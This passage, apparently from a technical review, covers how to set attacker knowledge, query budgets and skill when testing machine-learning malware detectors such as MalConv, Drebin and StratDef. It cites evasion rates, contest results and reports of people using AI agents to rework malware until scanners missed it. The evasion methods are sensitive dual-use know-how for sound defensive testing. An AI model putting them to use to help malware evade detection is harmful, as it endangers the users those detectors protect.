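The query budget often matters more. The comparison described earlier was between attacks that prepared files on a surrogate and attacks that used up to twenty label-only queries per file. The surrogate differed from the target only in its training files. McFadden and colleagues repeated the comparison with surrogates that resembled the target less and less.

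| How surrogate and target differ | Evasion rate of prepared files | Evasion rate with up to 20 queries | Average queries used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training files only | 59.4% | 96.6% | 3.6 |
| Type of model | 44.7% | 87.4% | 5.8 |
| Feature space | 42.5% | 78.8% | 7.6 |
| Type of model, feature space and training period | 41.3% | 73.0% | 8.5 |

Queries made up for much of what the attacker did not know. With twenty queries, an attacker whose surrogate was wrong in every respect did better than one with a closely matched surrogate and no queries. With very few queries, the order reversed. Averaged over all settings, the query attack needed up to three queries to overtake the prepared files, so a tester who allowed only one would have found it the weaker attack.

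Song and colleagues allowed 60 attempts per file, again with labels only. Their attack got 97.7% of malware past MalConv, 74.4% past EMBER, and between about 32% and 48% past the static scanners of the three commercial products. Against one of these products, choosing actions at random worked almost as well with the full budget, but the learning attack succeeded sooner. A small budget would therefore have shown a clear difference between the two attackers.

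A query budget also needs to specify which submissions count. After the attack by Song and colleagues succeeds, it removes unnecessary changes one at a time and resubmits the file after each removal to check that it still passes the detector. The published algorithm does not count these checks towards the budget of 60 attempts per file, so the true number of submissions can exceed 60. The attack also reuses information from one file on the next. Across 5,000 files, the budgeted attempts alone add up to as many as 300,000 submissions, which a vendor might notice even if no single file attracted attention.

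Other attacks use most of their queries for training, before altering the files that must evade detection. *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (2025) describes one against detectors of harmful network traffic. Its success rate climbed steeply between 200 and 1,000 queries and usually levelled off between 1,000 and 2,000. These numbers may not carry over to files, but a per-file limit would not count the training queries, so a threat model should also state a total. The same paper notes that too many queries could set off alarms.

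### How long each answer takes

Time can restrict an attacker before any formal budget does. Song and colleagues had to copy each altered file to a virtual machine and wait for the antivirus product to scan it, which took seconds or sometimes minutes. They tested the products with 1,000 samples instead of 5,000. At the speeds Ponte and colleagues measured, 60 queries take about 16 seconds if the detector only extracts static features and about eight minutes if it emulates the program each time.

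Building a modified file can take longer than getting the classifier's answer. If an attacker has to rebuild an Android app before every query and each rebuild takes 100 seconds, twenty queries take more than half an hour. Attacks that work out the changes on feature vectors and build the file only at the end avoid most of this time, but that isn't possible when the target accepts only real files.

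*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) uses an attack on Windows programs that relies only on the detector's scores and may enlarge a file by at most 5%. It runs up to 240 iterations per file, 40 at each of six levels of changes. This was slow even with 30 copies running in parallel, and the paper calls much larger searches impractical for a real attacker. That is reasonable for someone attacking thousands of files, but less so for someone who needs one file to pass and can wait a week. A slow remote service also doesn't restrict an attacker who has a copy of the model, as the Cylance researchers did.

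### Influence over later training data

The attacks above do not change the model. Demontis and colleagues call such influence exploratory, and call it causative when the attacker can also contaminate the training data. An outsider may gain causative influence without breaking into a system, because many detectors retrain regularly on files collected during use. The poisoning attacks on Drebin described earlier require causative influence.

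A query can have the same effect by accident. Song and colleagues assumed that their attacker had no access to training, and they avoided uploading altered malware to VirusTotal because antivirus companies use its files to retrain their models. The effect of an upload depends largely on the label it receives. A file that several products recognise becomes a useful example of evasive malware, while one that no product recognises may enter a training set as a benign program. A tester who uploads files during an experiment may therefore change the detectors under test.

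A threat model that includes causative influence should specify how many training files the attacker can supply, who labels them, and when the model next retrains. In one experiment, McFadden and colleagues updated detectors every month with 400 newly labelled apps, chosen because the detector's predictions for them were uncertain. An attacker who could supply 20 apps with uncertain predictions might provide 5% of the newly labelled apps in an update, even if they were a tiny fraction of all the apps the detector processed that month.

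## Setting the attacker's skill and effort

Before the test starts, a tester can write down what an attacker knows and can change. Skill is harder to set because it shows only in the results, which also depend on how strong the target is. If an attack gets 5% of files past a detector, the detector may be good or the attack may be poor, and the tester can't tell which from that figure. Attackers also have different kinds of skill. The Cylance researchers knew how to take programs apart and needed no expertise in machine learning.

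Few researchers measure the human effort behind an attack. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) reviewed the 1,549 papers accepted by four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021 and found 88 about attacks on machine learning. Three of the 88 gave a cost in money, which covered only expenses, and none counted the work people had done.

### Ways to represent skill

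Researchers usually represent skill by something they can control: the attack tool, the time and computing power it gets, how well it searches, or whether someone has adapted it to the defence.

Naming the attacker's tool is the easiest way to set the skill level, and it lets others repeat the test. But a tool's users may have far less skill than its developers, and a sophisticated method doesn't guarantee a better attack. *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier experiment in which harmless changes got 13% of malware past a detector when chosen at random, and 16% when chosen by a program trained with reinforcement learning. Fleshman and colleagues tried the same kind of attack on other detectors and found that using the trained program made no difference. In McFadden and colleagues' comparison, described earlier, however, the trained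 attacker beat the random one by 34 percentage points.

Time and computing power are easier to compare, but more of them helps an attacker only up to a point. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) examines an attack that shortlists changes using gradients, which are calculated from a model's parameters and show which changes should move its score fastest. The attack then tries a number of the shortlisted changes and keeps the best. Trying more at each step made the attack somewhat more effective, but the gains soon shrank because the attack had already used the gradients to pick out most of the changes that mattered.

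The same paper considers an attacker who cannot or does not compute gradients, and who picks candidate changes at random but otherwise searches in the same way. Comparing this attacker with one who uses gradients isolates the quality of the search, provided both try the same number of candidates. Giving both the same amount of time may produce a different result, since a random pick takes less computing. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, argue that tests of black-box attacks should count the attacker's own running time, and note that some attacks might then prove notably more successful.

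A tester can avoid choosing a single time limit by reporting the evasion rate at several. Suppose one attack gets 30% of files past a detector in an hour and 35% in a week, while another gets 5% in an hour and 80% in a week. An attacker with thousands of files to send out today is more dangerous with the first attack, while an attacker with one valuable target is more dangerous with the second.

Extra time may not help an attack that doesn't suit the defence. For example, random feature nullification makes a model ignore some randomly chosen features, so an attacker's changes may have no effect. Rashid and Such cite earlier work that found it effective only against attackers who also choose their features at random. A test with only that kind of attacker would make the defence look stronger than it is, however long the test ran. To design an adaptive attack, which is made for a particular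 defence, someone has to study how the defence works and where it might fail. The result then depends on how hard that person tries, and they are often the defence's developer, who has little reason to want it broken.

### StratDef's attacker profiles

Rashid and Such made the attacker's strength an explicit setting. Their defence, StratDef, picks one of its models at random to answer each query, using weighted probabilities. To test it, they trained four surrogates of different types on the defender's training data and ran eleven published attacks, each on the surrogate types it could handle. Each pairing of an attack with a surrogate produced one set of altered feature vectors. Together, the sets contained 4,608 distinct vectors for Android and 5,640 for Windows.

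They then gave each set a normalised evasion rate, R, against each model. For a set of n vectors, of which a share e evade the model, R is the product

n × e

scaled to lie between 0 and 100. The attacker profiles differ mainly in which sets they receive.

| Profile | Sets of altered vectors | Can observe transfer to the defender's models? | How test examples are drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | R of at most 40 | No | At random |
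| Medium | R from 40 to 80 | Yes | At random |
| Strong | R of at least 80 | Yes | More evasive sets are likelier |
| Random | Any R | Yes | At random |
| Universal | Only those made with universal perturbations | Yes | At random |

A universal perturbation is a single set of changes that works on many different files. The researchers calculate R against the surrogate used to build the attack if the attacker cannot observe transfer, and against the defender's models otherwise.

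R is based on the number of vectors an attack produces multiplied by the fraction that evade the model. Suppose the scaling sets the largest product to 100. A set of 500 vectors, half of which evade the model, has a product of 250. If that is the largest, its R is 100 and it goes to the strong attacker. A set of 100 vectors, 90 of which evade the model, has a product of 90 and an R of 36, so it goes to the weak attacker. Rashid and Such chose this measure because a stronger attacker can produce more evasive examples. That suits someone spreading malware widely, but an attacker who needs only one file to pass would prefer the second set.

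A more basic problem is that R describes an outcome rather than an ability. If the defender retrains the models and a set's R drops from 85 to 35, the set moves from the strong attacker to the weak one, even though no attacker has become less skilled. StratDef tended to lose accuracy as the attackers got stronger, but the definition largely guarantees this. Read literally, the definition is also circular, because StratDef selects its models by how they perform against each attacker, and the attackers receive their sets according to how those sets perform against the selected models.

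The profiles also differ in more than skill. The grey-box attacker in this evaluation supposedly knows nothing about the defender's models, yet the medium and strong profiles contain sets picked for their success against those models. A real attacker could only find out which sets work by trying them on the target, which requires query access, a capability.

Even the strong profile is not adaptive, because all the attacks were designed for single models and none accounts for a defence that switches between several. An attacker who knew about the switching would look for files that most of the models accept. The defender has also prepared for these particular attacks, because it uses the same attack data to select the models and decide how often each one answers. The profiles are still useful for measuring how quickly a defence gets worse as ready-made attacks succeed more often, but "low-success"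 and "high-success" would describe them better than "weak" and "strong".

Rashid and Such also varied a second setting, attack intensity (α), which is the share of inputs that are adversarial examples. It runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the remaining inputs are half benign files and half unaltered malware. With 1,000 inputs and α = 0.1, the test set would contain 100 adversarial examples, 450 benign files and 450 pieces of unaltered malware.

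Intensity describes how busy the attackers are, and a higher value does not make any single file harder to detect. Suppose an ordinary detector is right about 50% of adversarial examples and 95% of everything else. Its accuracy is then

0.50α + 0.95(1 − α)

which is 90.5% at α = 0.1 and 54.5% at α = 0.9, with exactly the same attacker. StratDef itself is less simple, because it also changes its choice of models with α. At α = 1 there are no benign files left, and a detector that flagged everything would score 100%. Accuracy at full intensity therefore needs a false positive rate beside it, measured on benign files.

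### Attacks that take little skill

Fleshman and colleagues tested attackers who knew nothing about their targets and mostly used ready-made tools. The targets were four commercial antivirus products and two machine-learning detectors that read a file's raw bytes: the neural network MalConv and an n-gram model, which looks for short sequences of bytes.

In one test, the researchers made up to ten random changes to each of 1,000 malicious files without altering what the files did. This got 783 files past one antivirus product, and 130 and 215 past the two most resistant products. It got 20 past MalConv and 3 past the n-gram model. In another test, they packed the malware, compressing it so that it unpacks itself when run. In a third, they used a public tool to inject malicious code into 13,560 benign programs.

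| Detector | Malware detected | Same malware detected after packing | Injected programs detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram model | 98.7% | 95.0% | 15.3% |
| MalConv | 97.2% | 92.2% | 18.8% |
| Antivirus 1 | 99.5% | 60.8% | 1.3% |
| Antivirus 2 | 64.9% | 56.5% | 1.2% |
| Antivirus 3 | 80.5% | 57.6% | 0.7% |
| Antivirus 4 | 91.9% | 95.2% | 32.9% |

The learned detectors did even worse on the injected programs than the table suggests, because they had flagged nearly as many of those programs before the injection. The same unskilled attacker could get 0.3% of files past the n-gram model with one tool and about 85% with another. A tester who picks one simple attack to represent low skill may therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate what unskilled attackers can do.

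The learned detectors also had an advantage in the first two tests because they flagged more files, which makes a detector harder to evade. They wrongly flagged 7.9% and 9.3% of benign files, against 0.6% to 6.6% for the antivirus products. After packing, they flagged between a quarter and a third of the benign files. MalConv had resisted random changes, but two years later the query attack by Song and colleagues got nearly all malware past it. The comparison is loose because Fleshman and colleagues had trained their own copy of MalConv, but the gap is too wide for that alone to explain.

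### What contests measure

Contests test a defence against people who have no stake in its success. Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition* describes a 2019 contest that gave contestants 50 malicious Windows files and the full parameters of three detection models. Contestants had to get the files past the models while keeping the files working. The organisers concluded in the abstract of a later talk, Hacktivity's *Machine Learning Evasion Competition* (2020), that a generic solution for all three models was not very hard to find.

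The 2020 contest gave attackers less information, since two of the three models were secret and contestants saw only labels. The rules, in Microsoft's *Machine learning security evasion competition 2020 invites researchers to defend and attack* (2020), also required every altered file to work in a sandbox and counted queries towards the ranking. About 60 people registered, and five got working malware past at least one model, according to CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020). Some of the others may never have tried.

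The winners, two researchers from a Brazilian university, got their files past all three models. They had also entered the defence contest, and one of the three models was their own detector, so their score reflects knowledge as well as skill. Another contestant had at first seemed to win, but during the last five days a bug had let the system accept altered files that crashed, and he lost first place when the organisers corrected the error. *Against All Odds* (2020), which describes the winning defence, stresses that it resisted a variety of attacks from independent attackers. That variety was limited, because only five contestants succeeded.

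One of the organisers also uploaded ten of the original files to VirusTotal, where on average 79% of the products detected them. The winners' versions lowered that figure to 62%, and an ordinary program for packaging files, not designed for evasion, lowered it to 53%. The sample is small, but the winners had prepared their versions for three particular models, and their skill in doing so was less useful against the products on VirusTotal.

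Organisers influence which skills a contest rewards. In 2020, ties went to whoever had used the fewest queries, and contestants submitted files much more slowly than the year before. In 2021, the organisers added a contest on phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) explains that web pages are easier to modify than malicious programs, so more people could take part. Apruzzese and colleagues studied the submissions. The winning team used 320 queries and was the last to finish, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first to finish. Both relied only on their knowledge of web pages. They would have swapped places if ranked by time, which Apruzzese and colleagues consider more important than the number of queries.

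### What real attackers do

Criminals may not need any of these attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found no sign of an attack that used gradients. They then obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector used deep learning. In July 2022 the detector was unsure about some 9,000 pages, which experts had to check by hand. Most were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small sample of the rest and found tricks known for decades.

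The pages in this data were near the detector's threshold. A very good attack would have produced pages that the detector confidently accepted, and those would not have been included. The researchers acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients, but say they cannot yet prove it. Phishing pages are also much easier to alter than programs, so simple tricks may be more effective against phishing detectors than against malware classifiers.

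Reports of "real-world" attacks on machine learning need similar care. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews well-known examples, mostly from MITRE's catalogue, and finds that in many of them nobody intended harm or the attack would not have achieved a real attacker's goal. The Cylance bypass was also carried out by researchers, who reported it to the vendor. It showed what outsiders could do, but it isn't evidence of how many criminals would make the same effort.

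Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that a defence that works only against attackers with limited knowledge still has value, because such attackers are more common. They also quote a practitioner who says that finding one evasive file takes little effort compared with building a tool that keeps producing varied files with no obvious common feature. If so, the number of people who can build such tools matters more than the number who understand gradients, and AI models that write software could quickly change how many people can build them.

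### Whether AI assistance replaces skill

An AI model may let a novice do what used to take an expert, or let an expert do more in the same time. There is far more evidence that people try to use AI to make evasive malware than evidence of how often that malware gets past a detector.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 had used Claude to develop malware, and 84.4% had used it for what MITRE calls defence evasion, which covers many ways of escaping notice, including switching off security software, and so is much wider than evading a learned detector. The researchers also scored how worrying each account's use of AI was. The account holder's technical skill, which was part of this score, correlated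 only weakly with the rest of it (0.28, or about 8% of the variation). This fits the idea that AI makes skill matter less, but the scores don't measure whether any attack worked.

Some attackers have automated evasion. *AI-based malware makes attacks stealthier and more adaptive* (Geller, 2025) reports that Google had found at least five families of malware that use AI to change and hide themselves. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a group linked to the Russian state that had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and rework it until the products no longer detected it. This resembles a query attack that needs little human labour.

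Anthropic argues that sophisticated attacks no longer need sophisticated attackers, and its report describes individuals who ran campaigns that would once have taken a skilled team. But the group with the self-repairing malware is weak evidence for that claim, because it was already experienced and AI mainly reduced its effort. Anthropic gives no detection rates for the reworked files.

Defenders' figures look less alarming. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (McBroom, 2026), a report for the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined 405 malware samples that involved AI in some way. Only 12 were found on computers the company protects, and its products blocked every sample that tried to reach a customer. Most of the others were demonstrations, security tests or researchers' uploads. But the 405 would not include malware that evaded the company's products or showed no trace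 of AI.

The press headline *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* (Kovacs, 2026) turns this into a stronger claim by treating the 12 samples as evidence about success. They show how many samples reached a protected computer, not how many would have got past a detector on arrival. Without the same figures for conventional malware, nobody can tell whether AI raised or lowered the success rate.

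In a June 2026 intrusion, an attacker logged in with stolen credentials, then mapped a company's network using a script that an AI model had apparently written. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) notes that signatures are ineffective against such one-off code. A learned detector doesn't need to have seen the same file before, so the case provides little evidence about evading one.

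Controlled studies can separate the effect of AI from the skill of the people who choose to use it. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial that the research organisation ran for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. In the trial, 157 people attempted hacking tasks, half of them with AI tools. The AI group did not do significantly better, and almost nobody solved the harder tasks. But this result was out of date within months. A follow-up study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), compared AI agents with humans and concluded that the AI of April 2026 made hacking abilities much more widely available than the models of 2025 had.

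Other studies suggest that the success of AI-assisted attacks still depends on the person. IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a hacking contest with 1,078 teams, 120 of them using AI agents. Experienced teams gained a good deal from AI, while less skilled ones did worse. Teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those that did may have differed in other ways. *Beyond Automation* (2026) randomly assigned 40 participants to work with or without an AI agent and gave them eight hours to break into a test network. The agent working alone failed to gain a foothold on any of the network's internal machines, but it ran only on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and other models might have done better.

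These trials measured hacking in general, not evasion of learned malware detectors. A direct test would give novices and experts the same malicious files, detector and number of hours, and assign an AI model to a randomly chosen half of each group. It would count the altered files that passed the detector and still worked. Someone testing a defence can also include an AI agent among the attackers, but should record the exact model, its instructions and its running time, because a result with one model may not hold for another.

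## Choosing which attackers to test, and whether the strongest is enough

Three levels of knowledge, two sets of permitted changes, three kinds of answer from the detector (none, a label or a score) and two levels of skill already make 36 different attackers. Few testers can run 36 attacks on every defence. One shortcut is to test only the strongest attacker, assuming that a defence which holds against it will hold against the rest.

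### The case for testing only the strongest

The idea comes from cryptography. In *La Cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for military ciphers. One of them, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher system must not need to be kept secret and must cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. By the system he meant the tables, code books and devices, not the key, which its users should be able to change at will. He reasoned that if too many people held the secret, the enemy could capture it in any engagement that one of them took part in, even if all of them were loyal.

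*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) applies the principle to machine learning and recommends assuming that the attacker knows exactly how a defence works. It allows the defender a small secret if the secret is easy to replace after a leak and attackers cannot extract it by querying the system. A new random choice for each file can meet both conditions, but little else in a malware detector does. A vendor cannot quickly replace the detector's features or training data, and an attacker with enough queries can estimate its weights.

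An attacker who knows more can also do everything that a less informed one can, simply by ignoring the extra knowledge. Let an attack a be any procedure that turns a malicious file z into an altered file a(z), and let S(k) be the set of attacks open to someone with knowledge k. For attackers with the same capability,

S(zero) ⊆ S(limited) ⊆ S(perfect)

where ⊆ means that the set on the right contains everything in the set on the left. Let d(a(z)) be 1 if the detector flags the altered file and 0 if it does not. An attacker who searches perfectly will get z past the detector whenever any of their attacks can, so the detection rate against them is

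R(k) = average over all z of [ min d(a(z)) over all a in S(k) ]

Adding attacks to the set can lower the minimum but never raise it. Therefore

R(perfect) ≤ R(limited) ≤ R(zero)

Suppose an attacker who knows nothing about a detector can get 15 of 100 files past it. An attacker with perfect knowledge can repeat those 15 attacks and may find others, so the detector will catch at most 85% of the files. If it catches 60%, no attacker with the same capability but less knowledge can lower that rate further. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of ten years of research on such attacks, and *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) both give this bound as a reason for perfect-knowledge tests.

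### Where the argument fails

Attackers who know different things can't always be ranked by strength. Someone with the training data but not the features can't run every attack open to someone with the features but not the data, and vice versa. If an attacker may know or not know each of four components (data, features, algorithm and parameters), there are 16 possible attackers. These form 120 pairs, and in 55 of them neither attacker is stronger. The same problem arises when attackers know different stages of a detection system, such as its signatures or its static model. It also arises when attackers differ in capability. An attacker who knows the whole model but can only add features is neither stronger nor weaker than one who knows nothing about the model but can also remove features.

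An attacker who knows everything and can make every change is still stronger than all the others, so testing against that attacker would still give a lower bound on the detection rate, but testers often can't simulate one. Ponte and colleagues found no stable public tools for attacking the dynamic stage of their Windows detector, so even their best-informed attacker knew only the signatures and the static model. The lowest detection rate they measured is therefore not a lower bound for attackers who can also attack the dynamic stage.

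The argument also assumes a perfect search, which no real attack performs. A poor attack misses evasive files that exist, so the measured detection rate is too high to serve as a lower bound. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defences for image classifiers whose developers had claimed robustness against attackers with full access. Seven relied on making gradients useless to the attacker, so evasive images still existed but were harder to find. New attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly. Against such a defence, a query attack that ignores gradients may beat a perfect-knowledge attack that depends on them. Tests of malware detectors have also found cases where more knowledge did not help the attacker.

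Pooling the results of several attacks partly corrects an overestimated detection rate. Suppose that, out of ten malware files, a perfect-knowledge attack gets files 1, 2 and 3 past a detector and a query attack gets files 3, 4, 5 and 6 past it. The detection rate is 70% against the first attack and 60% against the second. But an attacker with a copy of the model could also run the query attack on that copy, so the detection rate against that attacker should count all six evasions, which makes it 40%. Carlini and colleagues recommend combining attacks file by file in this way, and Ponte and colleagues did so within each of their threat models. The pooled rate may still be too high, because an untested attack might get another file through.

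Even with a perfect search for attacks, testing only an attacker who has a copy of the model doesn't show how much protection the vendor gets from limiting queries or keeping features secret. That attacker can query the copy without limit, so the result is the same whether the vendor allows five queries per file or five million. Measuring either protection requires comparing two attackers who differ only in their query limit or only in their knowledge of the features. Suciu and colleagues argue that overestimating attackers gives an inaccurate picture of the threat, since most security products use proprietary models. Carlini and colleagues partly agree, saying that a test of a spam filter whose attackers have no access to the model should look very different from a worst-case test of a self-driving car's vision.

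### How long a secret lasts

The usual reply is that secrecy may not last. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* warns that good results against poorly informed attackers depend on secrets that may be impractical to keep. CylancePROTECT's secrets were uncovered, and they had concealed a large flaw. SC Media reports that the video-game strings described earlier raised the score of a malicious version of Mimikatz, a password-stealing tool, from −852 to +999 on the product's scale, which runs from −1000 (most malicious) to +1000 (most benign).

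In a similar dispute, Kerckhoffs disagreed with experts who thought a cipher was good enough if it took three or four hours to break, because a military order needed to stay secret for only that long. He argued that some messages matter for longer, and that an enemy who has broken one message can immediately read every later message in the same key. Likewise, an attacker may need weeks to find a weakness in a malware classifier but only seconds to use it on the next file.

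However, Kerckhoffs wrote his requirements for systems that an army would use indefinitely. He thought many ingenious schemes would be good enough for a few people briefly exchanging letters. An antivirus product installed on millions of computers is like the army's system. A detector that one company runs on its own servers and replaces every few months is more like the scheme for private letters, and the company may retire it before attackers learn its secrets.

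### A worked comparison

The figures in this example are invented. Two defences wrongly flag the same share of benign files but detect different shares of altered malware.

| Attacker's knowledge | Detected by defence A | Detected by defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 95% | 85% |
| Limited | 90% | 80% |
| Perfect | 20% | 60% |

On the worst case alone, B wins by 60% to 20%. A tester who expects a particular mix of attackers can instead weight each detection rate by p, the share of attacks that come from that attacker:

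W = p(zero) × R(zero) + p(limited) × R(limited) + p(perfect) × R(perfect)

If 80% of attacks come from people with zero knowledge, 15% from people with limited knowledge and 5% from people with perfect knowledge, then

A: 0.80 × 95 + 0.15 × 90 + 0.05 × 20 = 90.5%

B: 0.80 × 85 + 0.15 × 80 + 0.05 × 60 = 83%

With a mix of 20%, 30% and 50%, A's score drops to 56% and B's to 71%, so B is the better choice.

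Reliable figures for the mix of attackers hardly exist, but the tester may not need them. A is 10 points better than B against both of the less informed attackers and 40 points worse against the one with perfect knowledge, so A has the higher overall score as long as fewer than 20% of attacks come from attackers with perfect knowledge. Judging whether the true share is above or below 20% is much easier than estimating it.

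The choice between A and B also depends on how much damage each successful attack does. In the first mix, attackers with perfect knowledge launch only 5 of every 100 attacks, but they account for 4 of the 9.5 that get past A. If each of their successful attacks does five times as much damage as anyone else's, B is slightly better, even though A stops more attacks.

A leak could turn the first mix into the second. If the number of attacks per month stays the same, A is 7.5 points ahead before the leak and 15 points behind after it. Over a year, A is ahead only if the secret is kept for more than eight months.

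Carlini and colleagues object to comparisons in which each defence does better against a different attack. They would compare the defences on the best attack for each file. That is right when the same attacker can use either attack, because they will use whichever works. But an attacker with zero knowledge can't simply choose a perfect-knowledge attack, so this method doesn't settle the choice between A and B. Such an attacker can try to learn more, though, and has more reason to do so against A. Going from limited to perfect knowledge raises an attacker's success rate from 10% to 80% against A, but only from 20% to 40% against B. A tester who treats the mix of attackers as fixed will therefore tend to overrate A.

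Average and worst-case performance can also conflict outside malware detection. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats them as separate goals for detectors of hate speech and misinformation, and notes that fitting a detector closely to common attacks may improve the average while worsening the worst case. A buyer who cares about both can set a minimum for the worst case, then choose the defence with the best weighted score among those that meet it. Only B meets a minimum of 50%, but both defences meet a minimum of 15%, in which case the choice depends on the mix of attackers.

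### A small grid of attackers

Five attackers and a few variations are usually enough to make these comparisons. The tester first chooses the malware samples, the false positive rate and the check that altered files still work, then uses the same ones for every attacker.

| Attacker | Knowledge | Capability | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified baseline | None | Sends the malware as it is | How much malware gets through without an attack |
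| Tool user | Roughly what the detector examines | Runs a public tool on its standard settings, one attempt per file | How much protection is left against cheap evasion |
| Transfer attacker | Features, algorithm and defence, but not the training data or parameters | Prepares files on a surrogate, one attempt per file | How well prepared files work without the trained model |
| Query attacker | Same as the transfer attacker | Same changes and surrogate, plus 20 label-only queries per file | How much the detector's answers help |
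| Perfect-knowledge attacker | Everything | Same changes, an attack designed for the defence, and unlimited queries to a private copy | How much protection is left once every secret is out |

The baseline also needs benign files, and the tester should run it with and without the defence. Carlini and colleagues point out that any loss of accuracy on benign files may be unacceptable where attacks are rare and a successful one does little harm.

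To represent an attacker who relies on existing tools, testers can use publicly available attack toolkits, as CERT/CC's notice on Cylance advised makers of security products to do. The tool has to suit the detector. For example, adding code that never runs will not affect a detector that watches what a program does. *Wild Patterns* uses this example to argue that even a "zero-knowledge" attacker must have some idea of the features the detector uses. Two or three dissimilar tools are better than one, because the results of simple attacks varied widely in the tests by Fleshman and colleagues.

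The transfer attacker's surrogate should include the defence. Leaving it out simulates an attacker who doesn't know the defence exists, and Carlini and colleagues regard resistance to such an attacker as a bare minimum that doesn't show whether the defence will withstand later attacks. The query attacker starts with the same knowledge and surrogate as the transfer attacker, so any difference between their results comes from the queries.

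The tester then changes one capability at a time, starting with the limits that the defence relies on. If the vendor restricts queries, the query attacker can try again with 200 per file. If the vendor hides scores, the same attacker can try again with access to them. If the developers assumed that attackers only add features, the perfect-knowledge attacker can remove some as well. *Wild Patterns* recommends raising the strength of an attack in steps and plotting the result as a curve. In its example of two hypothetical classifiers, the one that is more accurate without an attack becomes the less accurate one as the attack gets stronger, so a test at a single strength could favour either.

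Varying one attacker attribute at a time can miss the effects of combinations. For example, an attacker allowed to remove features may gain a lot if they know which features matter, but almost nothing otherwise. Evaluations should therefore give each variation to the attacker most likely to benefit from it, and include one attacker with perfect knowledge and every capability in the threat model.

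### Leaving an attacker out

An earlier result sometimes makes a test unnecessary. If the query attacker gets 90% of files past a detector, an attacker with perfect knowledge and the same permitted changes could do at least as well, so a resource-intensive adaptive attack would add little. If a perfect-knowledge attack gets few files through, skipping the query attack is less safe, because the first attack's search may have been poor and the query attack could still do better.

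A tester can also omit an attacker who could not exist where the detector will run. For example, if outsiders never learn the detector's verdicts, the tester does not need to simulate a query attacker. The tester needs evidence that this is so, because a detector's outputs can leak in unexpected ways, as ProofPoint's scores did in email headers.

Long running time is a weaker reason to leave out an attack. Ponte and colleagues left out attacks that query their whole system, because the system may have to emulate the program before returning a result. The attacks they did run used up to 500 queries per file. At the speeds they measured, 500 queries to the full system could take about 70 minutes for one file, and more than a month for their 700 malware samples processed one after another. Researchers with 37 systems can reasonably skip that test, but the delay would hardly stop a criminal with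 one valuable target. Ponte and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound on robustness. An attacker omitted for lack of time or tools should be listed in the results as "untested".

Developers may also exclude a capability from the threat model. Carlini and colleagues say that anyone who attacks a defence should respect its stated limits, and that success outside them is useful to know about but does not break the defence. They also expect a security defence's threat model to describe some realistic attacker. A developer who forbids removing features only because removal defeats the defence has not described one.

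An attacker's rarity is a reason to give it a small weight, but not to leave it out of the tests. In the invented example, dropping the 5% of attacks made with perfect knowledge and rescaling the rest would raise A's score from 90.5% to 94.2% and hide its one serious weakness.

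## Example: one Android detector against five levels of attacker

In 2017 Demontis and colleagues, two of whom had helped build the Android malware detector Drebin, tested it against five attackers, ranging from one who sends malware unaltered to one who knows every weight in the model. They ran the same tests on Sec-SVM, their hardened version of Drebin. Most of the apps came from the original 2014 work on Drebin, so the detection rates are out of date, but the model is simple enough to show exactly why some attackers do better than others.

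| Level | What the attacker knows | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified malware | Nothing | Sends the file as it is |
| Commercial obfuscation | Nothing | Runs the malware through DexGuard, a product that makes apps hard to take apart |
| Mimicry | The features | Collects other apps and makes the malware's features resemble those of the benign ones |
| Limited knowledge | The features and the learning algorithm | Trains a surrogate on the collected apps and changes the features with the largest weights in it |
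| Perfect knowledge | Everything, including the trained weights | Changes the features with the largest weights in the detector itself |

The first two attackers know equally little and differ only in that the second has a tool, although the researchers present the five levels as increasing in knowledge. Only those two levels involve real apps. For the other three, the researchers changed feature vectors, so they didn't have to build an altered app or check that it ran. They tested each of these three attackers twice, once only adding features and once also removing features from the code.

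DexGuard is meant to protect legitimate apps, not to hide malware. It can rename an app's own classes, encrypt strings such as web addresses, replace ordinary calls with indirect ones, and keep whole classes encrypted until the app runs. Most of these changes have little effect on Drebin, which relies largely on the manifest and the names of Android's own functions.

The mimicry attacker has no model to consult and estimates each weight by counting:

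ŵₖ = (share of malware with feature k) − (share of benign apps with feature k)

A hypothetical string found in 5% of malware and 40% of benign apps scores −0.35 (0.05 − 0.40), so the attacker adds it early. Counting scores each feature separately, but training sets the weights jointly. If two strings nearly always occur together, the model may put most of the weight on one of them, and the attacker can't tell which from the counts.

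### Changing the largest weights first

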